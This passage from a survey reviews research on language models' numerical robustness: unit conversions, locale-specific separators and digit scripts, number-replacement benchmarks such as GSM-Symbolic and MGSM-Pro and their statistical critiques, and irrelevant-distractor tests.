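That explanation can't account for all the errors, though. The test converts kilometres to metres, metres to centimetres and litres to millilitres. Skipping one of these conversions would make an answer off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so the 96 answers that are off by a factor of ten look more like conversions that Mistral attempted but got wrong by one decimal place. The responses don't show which process inside the model produced either kind of error.

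The failures also depend heavily on the template.

| Template | Questions with converted units | Correct | Wrong by a power of ten | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Volume | 200 | 98.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Difference Distance | 200 | 93.5% | 12 | 1 |
| Fraction of Capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 95 | 22 |
| Repeated Length | 300 | 44.3% | 158 | 9 |

Repeated Length and Fraction of Capacity account for 253 of the 265 power-of-ten errors. Both require multiplication, by the number of boards or by a share of the capacity, while the other two templates require addition or subtraction. Multiplication may cause Mistral to ignore the unit, but the templates also differ in their wording and units, so the test can't separate these causes. The overall score of 69.9% depends on the mix of templates, since Mistral scored 44.3% on the board questions and 98.0% on the combined-volume questions.

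Mistral also wrote little before answering. Its typical response to a question with converted units was 11 tokens long, barely enough for the final line. The Qwen systems typically wrote 168 to 205 tokens and lost no accuracy. This suggests that Mistral might have done better if it had written out more working, but Atta-Duncan didn't test this.

### Units in other tests

Results from Xu, Tan and colleagues suggest that written working helps with units. Their conversion questions ranged from "856 grams = ? milligrams" to sums that mix days and hours. In English, ChatGPT answered 48.00% correctly when asked directly and 77.33% when told to think step by step, but Llama2-70B scored 44.33% both ways. The same instruction had made ChatGPT worse at converting number words, so whether reasoning helps also depends on the kind of rewriting.

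A common mistake in that test was overlooking the ratio between two units, such as ten centimetres to a decimetre. Xu, Tan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recall such ratios. Yet when they added the necessary ratios to a prompt that already contained worked examples, ChatGPT's English score fell from 79.67% to 76.00%. For ChatGPT, at least, the main difficulty seems to have been applying the ratios rather than recalling them.

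ChatGPT solved at most 9% of problems from ancient Chinese mathematics books, which write numbers in characters and use old units. It solved more than 90% of ordinary English word problems. When the prompt explained the units, it still solved only 8% of the ancient problems. These problems also involve difficult fractions and a lot of number conversion, so the low score can't be attributed to the units alone.

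Units were harder than number words in the sentence-pair test as well. Mahendra and colleagues asked models to recognise, for example, that 40 millimetres is 4 centimetres and that 285 kilograms is not 285 grams. Of the 20 models in their main comparison, 19 scored lower on units than on number words. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, for instance, scored 78.1% on units, almost 15 points less than on number words. Fractions, decimals and percentages were too rare in the data to tell whether they are similarly hard.

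More recent models can also make mistakes when the unit changes partway through a solution. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution and asked them to finish it. In one problem, the question asks for hours, but the altered solution converts 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy on such changes. The experiment used 100 problems for each type of change, so a loss of that size amounts to only a handful of problems. It also altered the working rather than the question.

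The language of the question can also change the answer. In one example from *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Claude correctly read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English and found a speed of 0.004 metres per second. In Sinhala and Tamil, it read the same figure as two seconds and answered 4 metres per second. With only 25 problems of each type, the study doesn't show how common this error is.

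*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) tested seven open models on factual questions whose answers could be given in different currencies or other measurement systems. Accuracy varied considerably from one system to another. Chain of thought reduced the variation but required longer responses, which makes the models more expensive to run for people who use less common systems.

For the newest models, the closest evidence comes from data analysis. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered spreadsheets and other data files in 12 ways that preserved the correct answer. One change converted units along with their labels, and another replaced values with equivalent ones. Claude-Sonnet-5, the most robust of the eight models tested, failed an average of 9.10% of the altered versions of tasks it had originally solved. That figure covers all 12 changes, and converted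 units may account for little of it, because the models had particular trouble with changes to which rows counted as data and with information split across tables.

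## What happens with unfamiliar separators and digit scripts?

"4.359" is a little over four in English and more than four thousand in German. English writers put a point before the decimals and a comma between groups of three digits, while German writers do the reverse. In the German convention, 922.436,38 plus 4.359 is 926.795,38. Someone who reads the first number the German way but the second the English way gets 922.440,739.

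The first number in this sum, 922.436,38, shows how to read the separators. Its comma comes after the point and has only two digits after it, so the comma must mark the decimals and the point must separate groups of digits. The points in 9.628.240 must also separate groups, because a number can't have two decimal points. Without such clues, a reader has to rely on the surrounding text. For example, an attendance of 4.359 people must be in the thousands.

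The language of the text helps too, but it doesn't always settle which convention applies, because some languages use either the comma or the point as the decimal mark, depending on the country (CGPM, 2003). That resolution of the General Conference on Weights and Measures accepts both as decimal marks but allows neither between groups of digits, a rule that everyday writing often ignores. Rewriting 4,359 as 4.359 therefore preserves the value only if the rest of the question makes the convention clear.

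Models can also misread a number in ordinary notation because of its context. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) describes a problem about filling a pool of 120 cubic feet at $0.1 per cubic foot. Almost all the tested models calculated the cost correctly in dollars. When the price was 0.1 Haitian gourdes, they calculated as if it were 1 gourde, which makes the total ten times too large. This may be because people rarely use fractions of a gourde.

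### The same sums in six formats and 21 sets of digits

The main study of these changes is *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), whose title shows the same number in ordinary digits and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The researchers generated 500 arithmetic problems, 125 for each of the four basic operations. They removed 109 with numbers so large that every model failed on them in a trial run, and another 55 with numbers that didn't clearly belong to one format. The remaining 336 use whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits.

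One test keeps the ordinary digits and writes each sum with six combinations of decimal mark and digit grouping. The other replaces the digits with those of 20 other scripts. The questions have no story, so the models don't have to work out which operation to use. A typical question is "22 436,447 plus 4 359".

The four large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Reddy and colleagues instructed them to respond only with the answer, and left out chain of thought and calculators so that these wouldn't hide the effect of the notation. The results therefore describe something close to mental arithmetic, often with long numbers.

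### Swapping the comma and the point

How much accuracy falls depends on which answers count as correct. In the easier condition, Reddy and colleagues accepted the right value in any format, so 26795.447 was a correct answer to the question above. Some models did at least as well with the usual English separators as with none. The other five formats generally lowered accuracy, but most large models still handled them about as well as plain numbers.

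In the harder condition, the answer had to match the format of the question, so only 26 795,447 was correct. Accuracy was lowest when the comma and the point swapped roles. Some failures in this condition were right values in the wrong format, but Claude and GPT-4o mostly gave wrong values when the marks were swapped. Reddy and colleagues call these arithmetic errors and infer that the two models understood the notation but sometimes miscalculated. Wrong values can't establish that, because a model that misreads 4.359 as just over four will also give a wrong value.

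The researchers fitted a logistic regression to separate the effect of the format from the effects of the operation, the length of the numbers and the prompt. Logistic regression works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Each format has a coefficient, and *e* (about 2.718) raised to that coefficient is the share of the odds that remains.

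| Example | Decimal mark | Between groups | Share of numbers in sampled text | Coefficient | Odds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | Point | Comma | 63.33% | 0 (baseline) | 100% |
| 922 436.38 | Point | Thin space | 8.25% | −0.991 | 37% |
| 922'436,38 | Comma | Apostrophe | 2.08% | −1.278 | 28% |
| 9,22,436.38 | Point | Comma, with Indian grouping | 9.51% | −1.342 | 26% |
| 922 436,38 | Comma | Thin space | 10.22% | −1.460 | 23% |
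| 922.436,38 | Comma | Point | 6.61% | −2.259 | 10% |

The swapped format has a coefficient of −2.259, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.10 and would lower an accuracy of 90% to about 48%. Each extra token per digit has a coefficient of −0.514, which multiplies the odds by about 0.60 and would lower the same accuracy to 84%. Multiplication was harder still, with odds about 5% of those for addition.

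These estimates combine all the prompting conditions, including those that required a matching format. Part of each penalty may therefore come from writing the answer rather than reading the question.

The apostrophe format is the rarest in the public text collections that Reddy and colleagues sampled, yet it did less harm than the swapped format, so rarity alone doesn't explain the order in the table. An apostrophe is unusual between digits, but it has no competing meaning as a decimal mark. The researchers also suggest that points between digit groups cause confusion because they often appear in training text in internet addresses rather than calculations.

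Gemini 2.5 Pro scored poorly on numbers with separators even when any answer format was acceptable. It splits numbers into single digits, whereas GPT-4o and Llama take up to three digits at a time. Reddy and colleagues can't fully explain the low score but think this splitting contributes to it. Their results also cast doubt on that explanation, because the much smaller Qwen3 4B splits numbers the same way and its best scores were comparable to those of the large models.

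### Digits from other scripts

Changing the digit script lowered accuracy far more, by an average of about 66 to 87%. The wording stayed in English, and the answer had to be in the same script as the numbers. Reddy and colleagues don't specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, but either way the models lost at least about two-thirds of their correct answers.

The models could usually read these digits. When asked only to convert 30 numbers from each script into ordinary digits, Claude got all 30 right in 18 of the 20 scripts, GPT-4o and Llama in 16, and Gemini in 13. But Claude converted only about 7% of the numbers in Osmanya, a script for Somali. Several models mistook Osmanya for Osage, an unrelated North American script.

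A model that can convert Thai digits could, in principle, convert the numbers, do the sum and convert the result back, but an answer-only prompt gives it no room to write down those steps. Some models may also have calculated correctly but answered in ordinary digits, which no condition in this test accepted. The 66 to 87% therefore covers reading, calculating and writing together, so we can't assume it is all misreading.

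The smaller models often failed to convert the numbers, the step before the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B converted 62% of them and Gemma 3 4B converted 33%, while the other three converted 4% or less.

A second regression covered 15 scripts, leaving out Gemini and five scripts on which scores were often zero. All 15 significantly lowered the odds of a correct answer. With Perso-Arabic digits, the most common in the sampled text after ordinary digits, the odds were 28% of those with ordinary digits. They were about 14% with Devanagari digits and about 13% with Khmer digits, although Devanagari digits were 13 times as common. Frequency therefore explains only part of the difference between scripts.

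Chinese had the largest penalty, with the odds of a correct answer falling to about 3% of the baseline. But the Chinese test differed from the others because the published prompts write numbers with characters for hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands, so a model has to interpret a number phrase instead of swapping ten symbols. ChatGPT also did much worse on Chinese number words than on English ones in the conversion test by Xu, Tan and colleagues.

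### Hints, examples and a table of digits

Telling the models the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Translating the operation word, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script raised the odds of a correct answer by about 45%. The best prompt, which was entirely in that language and listed each digit next to its ordinary equivalent, raised the odds by about 79%. That recovers only part of the loss. For Devanagari, the odds would rise from about 14% to 24% of those for ordinary digits.

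With unfamiliar separators, two worked examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. The examples also helped some small models, including Qwen3 4B, do better in the harder condition than they had when any format was acceptable. This suggests that many failures came from writing the answer in the wrong format.

Stating the decimal mark and the grouping separator appears to have roughly doubled the odds of success when a matching format was required, although it helped much less than the examples did. The regression coefficient is −0.793 without this hint and −0.075 with it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the hint had a negligible effect because its coefficient is so small, but the regression appears to compare each prompt with the condition that accepted any format, rather than with the same task without the hint.

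Hints had a small effect in translation too. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, asked five small models to translate sentences between English and German and adapt the times, dates and numbers. Stating the conventions in the prompt raised the average score from 50.3% to 53.3%. Kaye reports this as statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.0106 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.0083. The gain met the threshold when the prompts also specified British English and the German of Germany. For numbers alone, the hints helped three models, made one slightly worse and made one clearly worse.

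Examples made a much larger difference in *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026), which tested 71 models on reading numbers in ordinary and Eastern Arabic digits. Average accuracy rose from 28.76% without examples to 74.45% with three, and GPT-4's rose from 34.29% to 98.57%. Three examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 to read digits, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give. The published scores combine both kinds of digits, so readers can't tell which was harder.

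### When the arithmetic is hidden in the number

Replacing each digit with its Thai equivalent doesn't change a number's structure, so a table of ten symbols is enough to decode it. Decoding number words can also require knowing how the language builds them. "Twenty-three" means 20 + 3, but the Bengali word for 29 is built as 30 − 1, and Birom expresses 29 as 2 × 12 + 5.

Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, tested whether models can work out unfamiliar number systems. They took 10 puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students, each about the numbers of a different language. They replaced the original words with letters or invented words so that the models wouldn't recognise them. They then wrote each puzzle with the operation unstated ("A B"), with a familiar sign ("A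 + B"), or with an unfamiliar symbol or word in place of the sign.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored at or near the maximum with familiar signs. Without them, neither o1-mini nor a small version of DeepSeek-R1 could solve the puzzles consistently. Using an unfamiliar symbol instead didn't reliably help, even though it showed where the operation was. The models apparently struggled most to infer that two adjacent number words should be added or multiplied.

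GPT-4 and o1-mini had little trouble with simple puzzles that changed only one other feature of the number system: the base, the reading direction, or whether the parts were added or subtracted. On the puzzles with unstated operations, naming the language helped o1-mini more than explaining that number words can imply addition or multiplication. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran each puzzle five times, but they used only 10 puzzles and models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

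### Local number formats in word problems

Unfamiliar digits do much less harm when a model can write out its solution. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, translated 250 school problems into standard Arabic and five dialects. In one condition, they changed only the numerals, so 252 became ٢٥٢ in every variety except Moroccan Arabic, which uses ordinary digits. Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points in the other five varieties.

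Some individual answers changed even though the average effect was small. For three Gemma 4 models, the new numerals turned 103 right answers wrong and 114 wrong answers right, out of 3,987 pairs of questions. With names, places and currencies adapted as well, GPT-5.4 scored 89.7%, compared with 89.1% for the plain translations.

These results are compatible with the large losses in bare arithmetic because the tasks differ in several ways, any of which could account for the gap. The models in the Arabic test could show their working, although Abo Mokh and colleagues switched off the separate reasoning modes of the newer ones. The prompt didn't require an answer in Arabic digits, and school problems mostly use smaller numbers. The test didn't cover rarer scripts or word problems whose values change along with the language, as in *MGSM-Pro* (2026).

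Scoring programs, like models, can misread local number formats. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a widely used program that treats every point as a decimal mark and so reads the French answer "2.000" as 2. When they corrected how the program extracted answers and rescored the same responses, GPT-5's score on French word problems rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. Gemma 3 27B had often answered in Bengali digits, and its score on the Bengali problems rose from 45.2% to 86.4%.

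After Peter and colleagues also corrected faulty translations and unclear questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98.8% of the problems in both French and Bengali. The model's unexplained low score in the tests by Reddy and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of a general problem with arithmetic in other languages.

A misread separator can also cause a wrong answer to be marked right. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a scoring program read the Greek answer "114.200" as 114.2 and marked it wrong. The same program removes commas, so it reads the Greek "3,5" as 35 and would accept it if the correct answer were 35.

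## What happens when the numbers are replaced by other numbers?

Models usually lose some accuracy when the numbers change, but the loss varies widely. On English-language school problems with carefully checked replacements, it ranges from nothing to about 17 percentage points. Researchers disagree about what causes the loss.

When the pens problem has 236 pens instead of 192, a model that still answers 48 has probably memorised the original. One that answers 58 instead of the correct 59 may be worse at the new division, and one that switches to multiplication has an unstable method. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

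### GSM-Symbolic's templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template lets a program change Sophie's name, the nephew and all the numbers, as long as the parts still add up to the total.

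The program filled each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten versions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved. They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

The table shows answer accuracy for six of the models. The first column of scores covers the 100 original problems, and the others are averages over 50 new versions of them.

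| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

When only the names changed, scores did not fall for five of the six models and fell by 0.6 points for the other. Changing only the numbers lowered four models' scores by 2.7 to 5.3 points. Phi-3-medium's score did not fall when only the numbers changed, but it fell by 6.5 points when the names changed too. Harder arithmetic can't easily explain that drop, unless the two sets used different ranges of numbers. The strongest models' scores barely changed. For example, GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9%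 with both changes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also published a chart in which all 22 models shown lose accuracy, from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for an early Mistral model. Some of these figures don't match the table. For example, the chart shows Llama3-8b losing 1.3 points, although it scored 0.6 points higher on the new versions than on the 100 originals. The chart's losses seem to be measured from scores on the full GSM8K test set. Another chart gives Phi-3-medium a starting score of 87.3%, which isn't a possible score on 100 questions.

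Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some test problems had leaked into the training data (contamination). They also hypothesize more broadly that current language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. As further evidence, they cite the large variation in scores between sets of new versions, which exceeded 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Lengthening each problem by two conditions also lowered accuracy, from 79.1% to 41.8% for Gemma2-9b-it and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. In a separate test, adding irrelevant clauses caused even larger losses in many models.

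### Objections to the statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that variation between the sets is expected. A model that solves 79.1% of questions on average won't solve exactly 79 in every set of 100. If each question is an independent trial with probability *p* of success, the standard deviation of the number correct is √(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)), which is about 4.1 questions for *p* = 0.791. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0, less than this calculation predicts, probably because some templates are reliably easier than others.

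Chance also affects the starting score, which comes from only 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%. Its score of 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that range. This comparison is a weak test, though, because it ignores that the new versions come from the same 100 problems.

Ivanova and colleagues also argue that the new arithmetic may be harder. The template for Sophie's toys draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original 62 and 14. They measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This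 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the templates. For Llama3-8b, which lost nothing, the gap was 0.8 points.

One template out of 100 is enough to show that larger numbers could have caused the overall drop, but not that they did. Calculation errors may also explain part of the loss on longer problems. A model that gets 95% of its calculations right will get three in a row right 86% of the time, but six in a row only 74% of the time.

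Ivanova and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the paper didn't discuss a possible mismatch between the old and new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues address this in the version published in 2025, where they write that they deliberately chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K and that the models stay accurate at arithmetic within them.

A later paper, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), compared the whole numbers in the 100 original problems with those in the 5,000 new ones and found that the new numbers tend to be larger. The largest gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points, meaning that for some value, the share of numbers below it is 12 points lower in the new problems than in the originals. The difference is statistically significant.

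Długosz and colleagues also reran the test on 20 of the open models. They fitted a logistic regression that gave each template its own difficulty, so that they could compare new versions with their original problem. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

They then added a measure of how large the numbers in each question are:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* stands for each whole number written in digits. For the pens problem, γ is log₁₀(192) + log₁₀(4), or about 2.89. Replacing 192 with 1,920 would raise γ by 1. Once the regression controlled for γ, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant. The effect also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried.

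A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect small effects reliably. If the changes had no effect, we would expect about one model in 20 to show a significant result by chance, not eight. The evidence therefore supports a real loss in some small models, caused partly by larger numbers, but not the general conclusion that language models can't reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, describes such models as handling elementary arithmetic robustly.

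### Replacing numbers automatically

Writing templates by hand is slow. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues automated the work. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to interpret and edit each problem, and ordinary code to check the results. One of their examples is a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The question asks for the total, which is 72. The process has six steps:

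1. **Find the calculation.** The model writes the solution as *A* + *A*/*d*, where *A* is 48 and *d* is 2. Code works out 48 + 48/2 and rejects the problem unless the result matches the stored answer.
2. **Set limits.** The model lists which numbers may change and what they must still satisfy. For example, *A* has to be a whole number because it counts clips.
3. **Choose new numbers.** The model changes *A* to 30 and *d* to 5, and code checks them against the limits.
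4. **Recompute the answer.** Code puts the new numbers into the same formula: 30 + 30/5 = 36.
5. **Plan the edits.** The model lists the exact phrases to replace. "48 of her friends" becomes "30 of her friends", and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".
6. **Edit and check.** Code makes only those replacements, then checks that the new numbers appear and that no old ones remain where they should have changed.

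The fifth step needs the most care. The 2 in the formula appears in the text only as "half", so inserting a 5 could produce a story in which Natalia sells 5 clips in May, which is a different problem. If a number appears twice, as when a story says that each chair holds two people and later mentions "two people" again, both mentions have to change.

Barker and colleagues started with problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved in their original form. After the six steps, an automatic audit removed any rewritten problem that looked inconsistent, leaving 732 of 1,885 problems from GSM8K (39%), 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS (94%), and 570 of 593 from MultiArith (96%), another set of short word problems. Three models then attempted the rewritten problems.

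| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.25% | 87.84% | 98.81% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95% | 80.60% | 96.62% | 98.25% |
| Gemma4 31B | 81.35% | 74.18% | 98.25% | 98.42% |

The original scores cover 2,000 GSM8K problems, including those that GPT-OSS got wrong, so the first two columns cover different sets of questions. Barker and colleagues instead measure each model's drop from 100%, which is 12.16 points for GPT-OSS, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.82 for Gemma4.

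That starting point is too high for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, because only GPT-OSS was known to have solved every source problem. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals, so it can have solved at most 86.3% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Measured from 86.3%, its loss would be about 12 points instead of 26. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a loss of about 7 points instead of 19. Both estimates assume the 732 problems that passed the audit are typical of the 1,885. Even for GPT-OSS, choosing problems it had already solved exaggerates the loss somewhat.

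Faulty questions may account for some of the rest. In one example that Barker and colleagues print as valid, each table at a wedding needs "$3 place settings" at $12 each, and the stray dollar sign before the 3 could mislead a solver. GSM8K problems are longer and more varied than those in the other two sets, and a low share of them passed the audit, which suggests that they are harder to rewrite without mistakes. GSM8K therefore has both the largest drops and the highest likelihood of undetected faults. Some long responses may also have counted as errors because they stopped early or because the scoring program couldn't find the final answer.

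Still, the near-perfect scores on MAWPS and MultiArith show that these models can apply the same method to new numbers almost every time on short, direct problems.

### New numbers in nine languages

*MGSM-Pro* uses human-checked templates in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. It covers 248 problems from MGSM, a multilingual set derived from GSM8K, and includes five new versions of each. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated templates and supplied local names to replace the English ones. Only numbers written as digits change, so in a problem where Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three for breakfast, the 16 can change but the "three" stays the same.

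The models wrote out their steps in English, with their separate reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. The table shows accuracy on the original problems and on the versions with new numbers, for English and averaged over all nine languages.

| Model | English, original | English, new numbers | Average, original | Average, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 94.4% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
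| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 83.1% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 91.5% | 83.9% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 92.8% | 81.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 81.5% | 79.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.4% | 93.5% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 81.6% | 71.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1% | 87.7% | 58.9% | 55.6% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest model overall, lost 4.0 points on average. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest on the original problems, fell from 85.5% to 68.1% in English. But a high starting score didn't guarantee a small loss. GPT-4.1 began 7.3 points above Qwen 3 32B in English and ended 6.2 points below it.

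As in the earlier templates, changing names affected scores much less than changing numbers. New names alone lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's average by 1.1 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.2. Changing both names and numbers and adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores further, to 84.1% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 27.7% for Llama 3 70B, which had scored 51.8% on the originals. With all these changes, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from third place to seventh among the 18 models.

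GPT-OSS-120B lost only 2.9 points in English on *MGSM-Pro*, compared with 12.16 on the automatically rewritten GSM8K problems. The gap has several possible causes because the two tests use different questions and settings. But both draw on GSM8K, and one obvious difference is that people checked the *MGSM-Pro* templates. This makes it more likely that faulty questions and the counting method inflated the larger figure.

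Replacing the numbers doesn't always reduce accuracy more in languages with less training data. DeepSeek V3 lost 5.7 percentage points in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 10.0 in Twi, a language of Ghana. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost between 10.9 and 14.2 points in every language. An automated judge attributed most of Gemini's English errors to arithmetic, which would explain why its losses varied so little between languages. Gemini was still much less accurate in Twi overall. Its accuracy there fell from 65.3% to 51.5%, a larger relative drop than in English.

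The results show that testing a model on only one set of numbers can give a misleading picture of it, and *MGSM-Pro* recommends testing at least five versions of each problem. The results don't show how these models would do with their full reasoning modes.

### Changed numbers in fact-checking

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested models on fact-checking. They gave the models real claims with supporting or contradicting evidence and asked whether each claim was true or false. They then changed numbers in the true claims so that the claims no longer matched the evidence. A model that checks the numbers should now answer "false".

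The table shows the six kinds of change and how often three of the models correctly rejected the altered claim. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Change | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different number in words | 12 → fifteen | 86.38% | 56.81% | 68.54% |
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 dollars → about 1200 dollars | 93.53% | 68.24% | 87.65% |
| Wrong range | 25 percent → between 30 and 40 percent | 92.02% | 75.00% | 82.45% |
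| Random number of the same length | 100,000 → 423,823 | 89.20% | 78.87% | 91.08% |
| Minus sign added | 4% → −4% | 33.33% | 25.49% | 62.75% |
| Digits hidden | 100,000 → ####### | 19.72% | 11.27% | 10.80% |

The abstract reports that accuracy fell by up to 62%, even for leading proprietary systems. Drops that large came from adding minus signs and hiding digits, not from replacing one number with another. Some were even larger, such as the 74-point drop for GPT-4o-mini, which accepted 85.38% of the original true claims but rejected only 11.27% of those with hidden digits.

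Both changes are debatable tests of numeracy. When the digits were hidden, the models often filled in the missing number from the evidence and judged the completed claim true. Aarnes and Setty count that as an error, but a claim with no number isn't clearly false, and the models had no option to say they couldn't tell. The models often dismissed the minus sign as a typing error, as a human reader might. That part of the test had only 51 claims.

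When a random number replaced the original, the models rejected between 78.87% and 96.71% of the resulting claims across the 11 model settings in the main results. In nine settings, that was higher than the share of original claims that the model had correctly accepted, so the paper lists it as a gain in accuracy. But the models tended to answer "false" too readily, which helps whenever a change makes "false" the right answer, so the gain doesn't mean that wrong numbers made the task easier. The models correctly labelled more than 92% of the original false claims but only 72% to 87% of the true ones.

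The models missed more of the changed numbers when they were written in words, but the wording itself probably wasn't the main problem. When Aarnes and Setty spelled out the correct number, accuracy changed by less than 3 points in all settings except GPT-4o-mini's, where it rose by 7.57. For the false versions, they raised the number by only 10% before writing it in words. A discrepancy that small is easy to dismiss as rounding. In one case, a model without altered examples in its prompt treated the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor.

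## What happens when irrelevant numbers or typing errors are added?

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* that adding one unrelated sentence containing a number lowered accuracy on school problems by about 2 percentage points for leading commercial models and by 6 to 16 points for small open models. Typing errors and stray punctuation usually lower accuracy too, although some small changes to a prompt have raised it.

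Distractors and typing errors test a model in different ways. A distractor, such as the 35 notebooks in the pens problem, adds an irrelevant number but leaves the original text intact. Typing errors change the text itself through misspelt words, stray punctuation or extra spaces. They can also alter a digit, which changes the question.

### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC test set in 2023 by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. They varied the added sentence to produce 58,052 questions. The added sentences read as ordinary English, unlike the "(not 30)" insertions that Xu and colleagues used a year earlier.

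In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. When prompted to break the problem into smaller questions, OpenAI's Codex used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered $96, which is also wrong, though that calculation didn't use the 10.

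Codex with chain of thought fell from 95.0% on the 100 original problems to 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 of these questions, and GPT-3.5 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. Codex solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This measure is demanding because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

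Shi and colleagues' choice of problems probably exaggerates the drop, because they kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Codex solved just 60.3% of a wider GSM8K sample, so some of its 95 correct answers may have been so marginal that any change in wording could have made them wrong.

This selection can't explain why some added sentences lowered scores more than others. Codex scored 80.7% when the sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, but 63.1% when it was on topic. It scored 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem and 76.6% when it introduced an unrelated name. The size of the added number mattered less. Codex scored 70.2% when it was similar in size to the problem's own numbers and 74.6% when it was very different.

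In GSM-NoOp, a companion to GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues made the added material look even more relevant, often by having it describe the objects being counted. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

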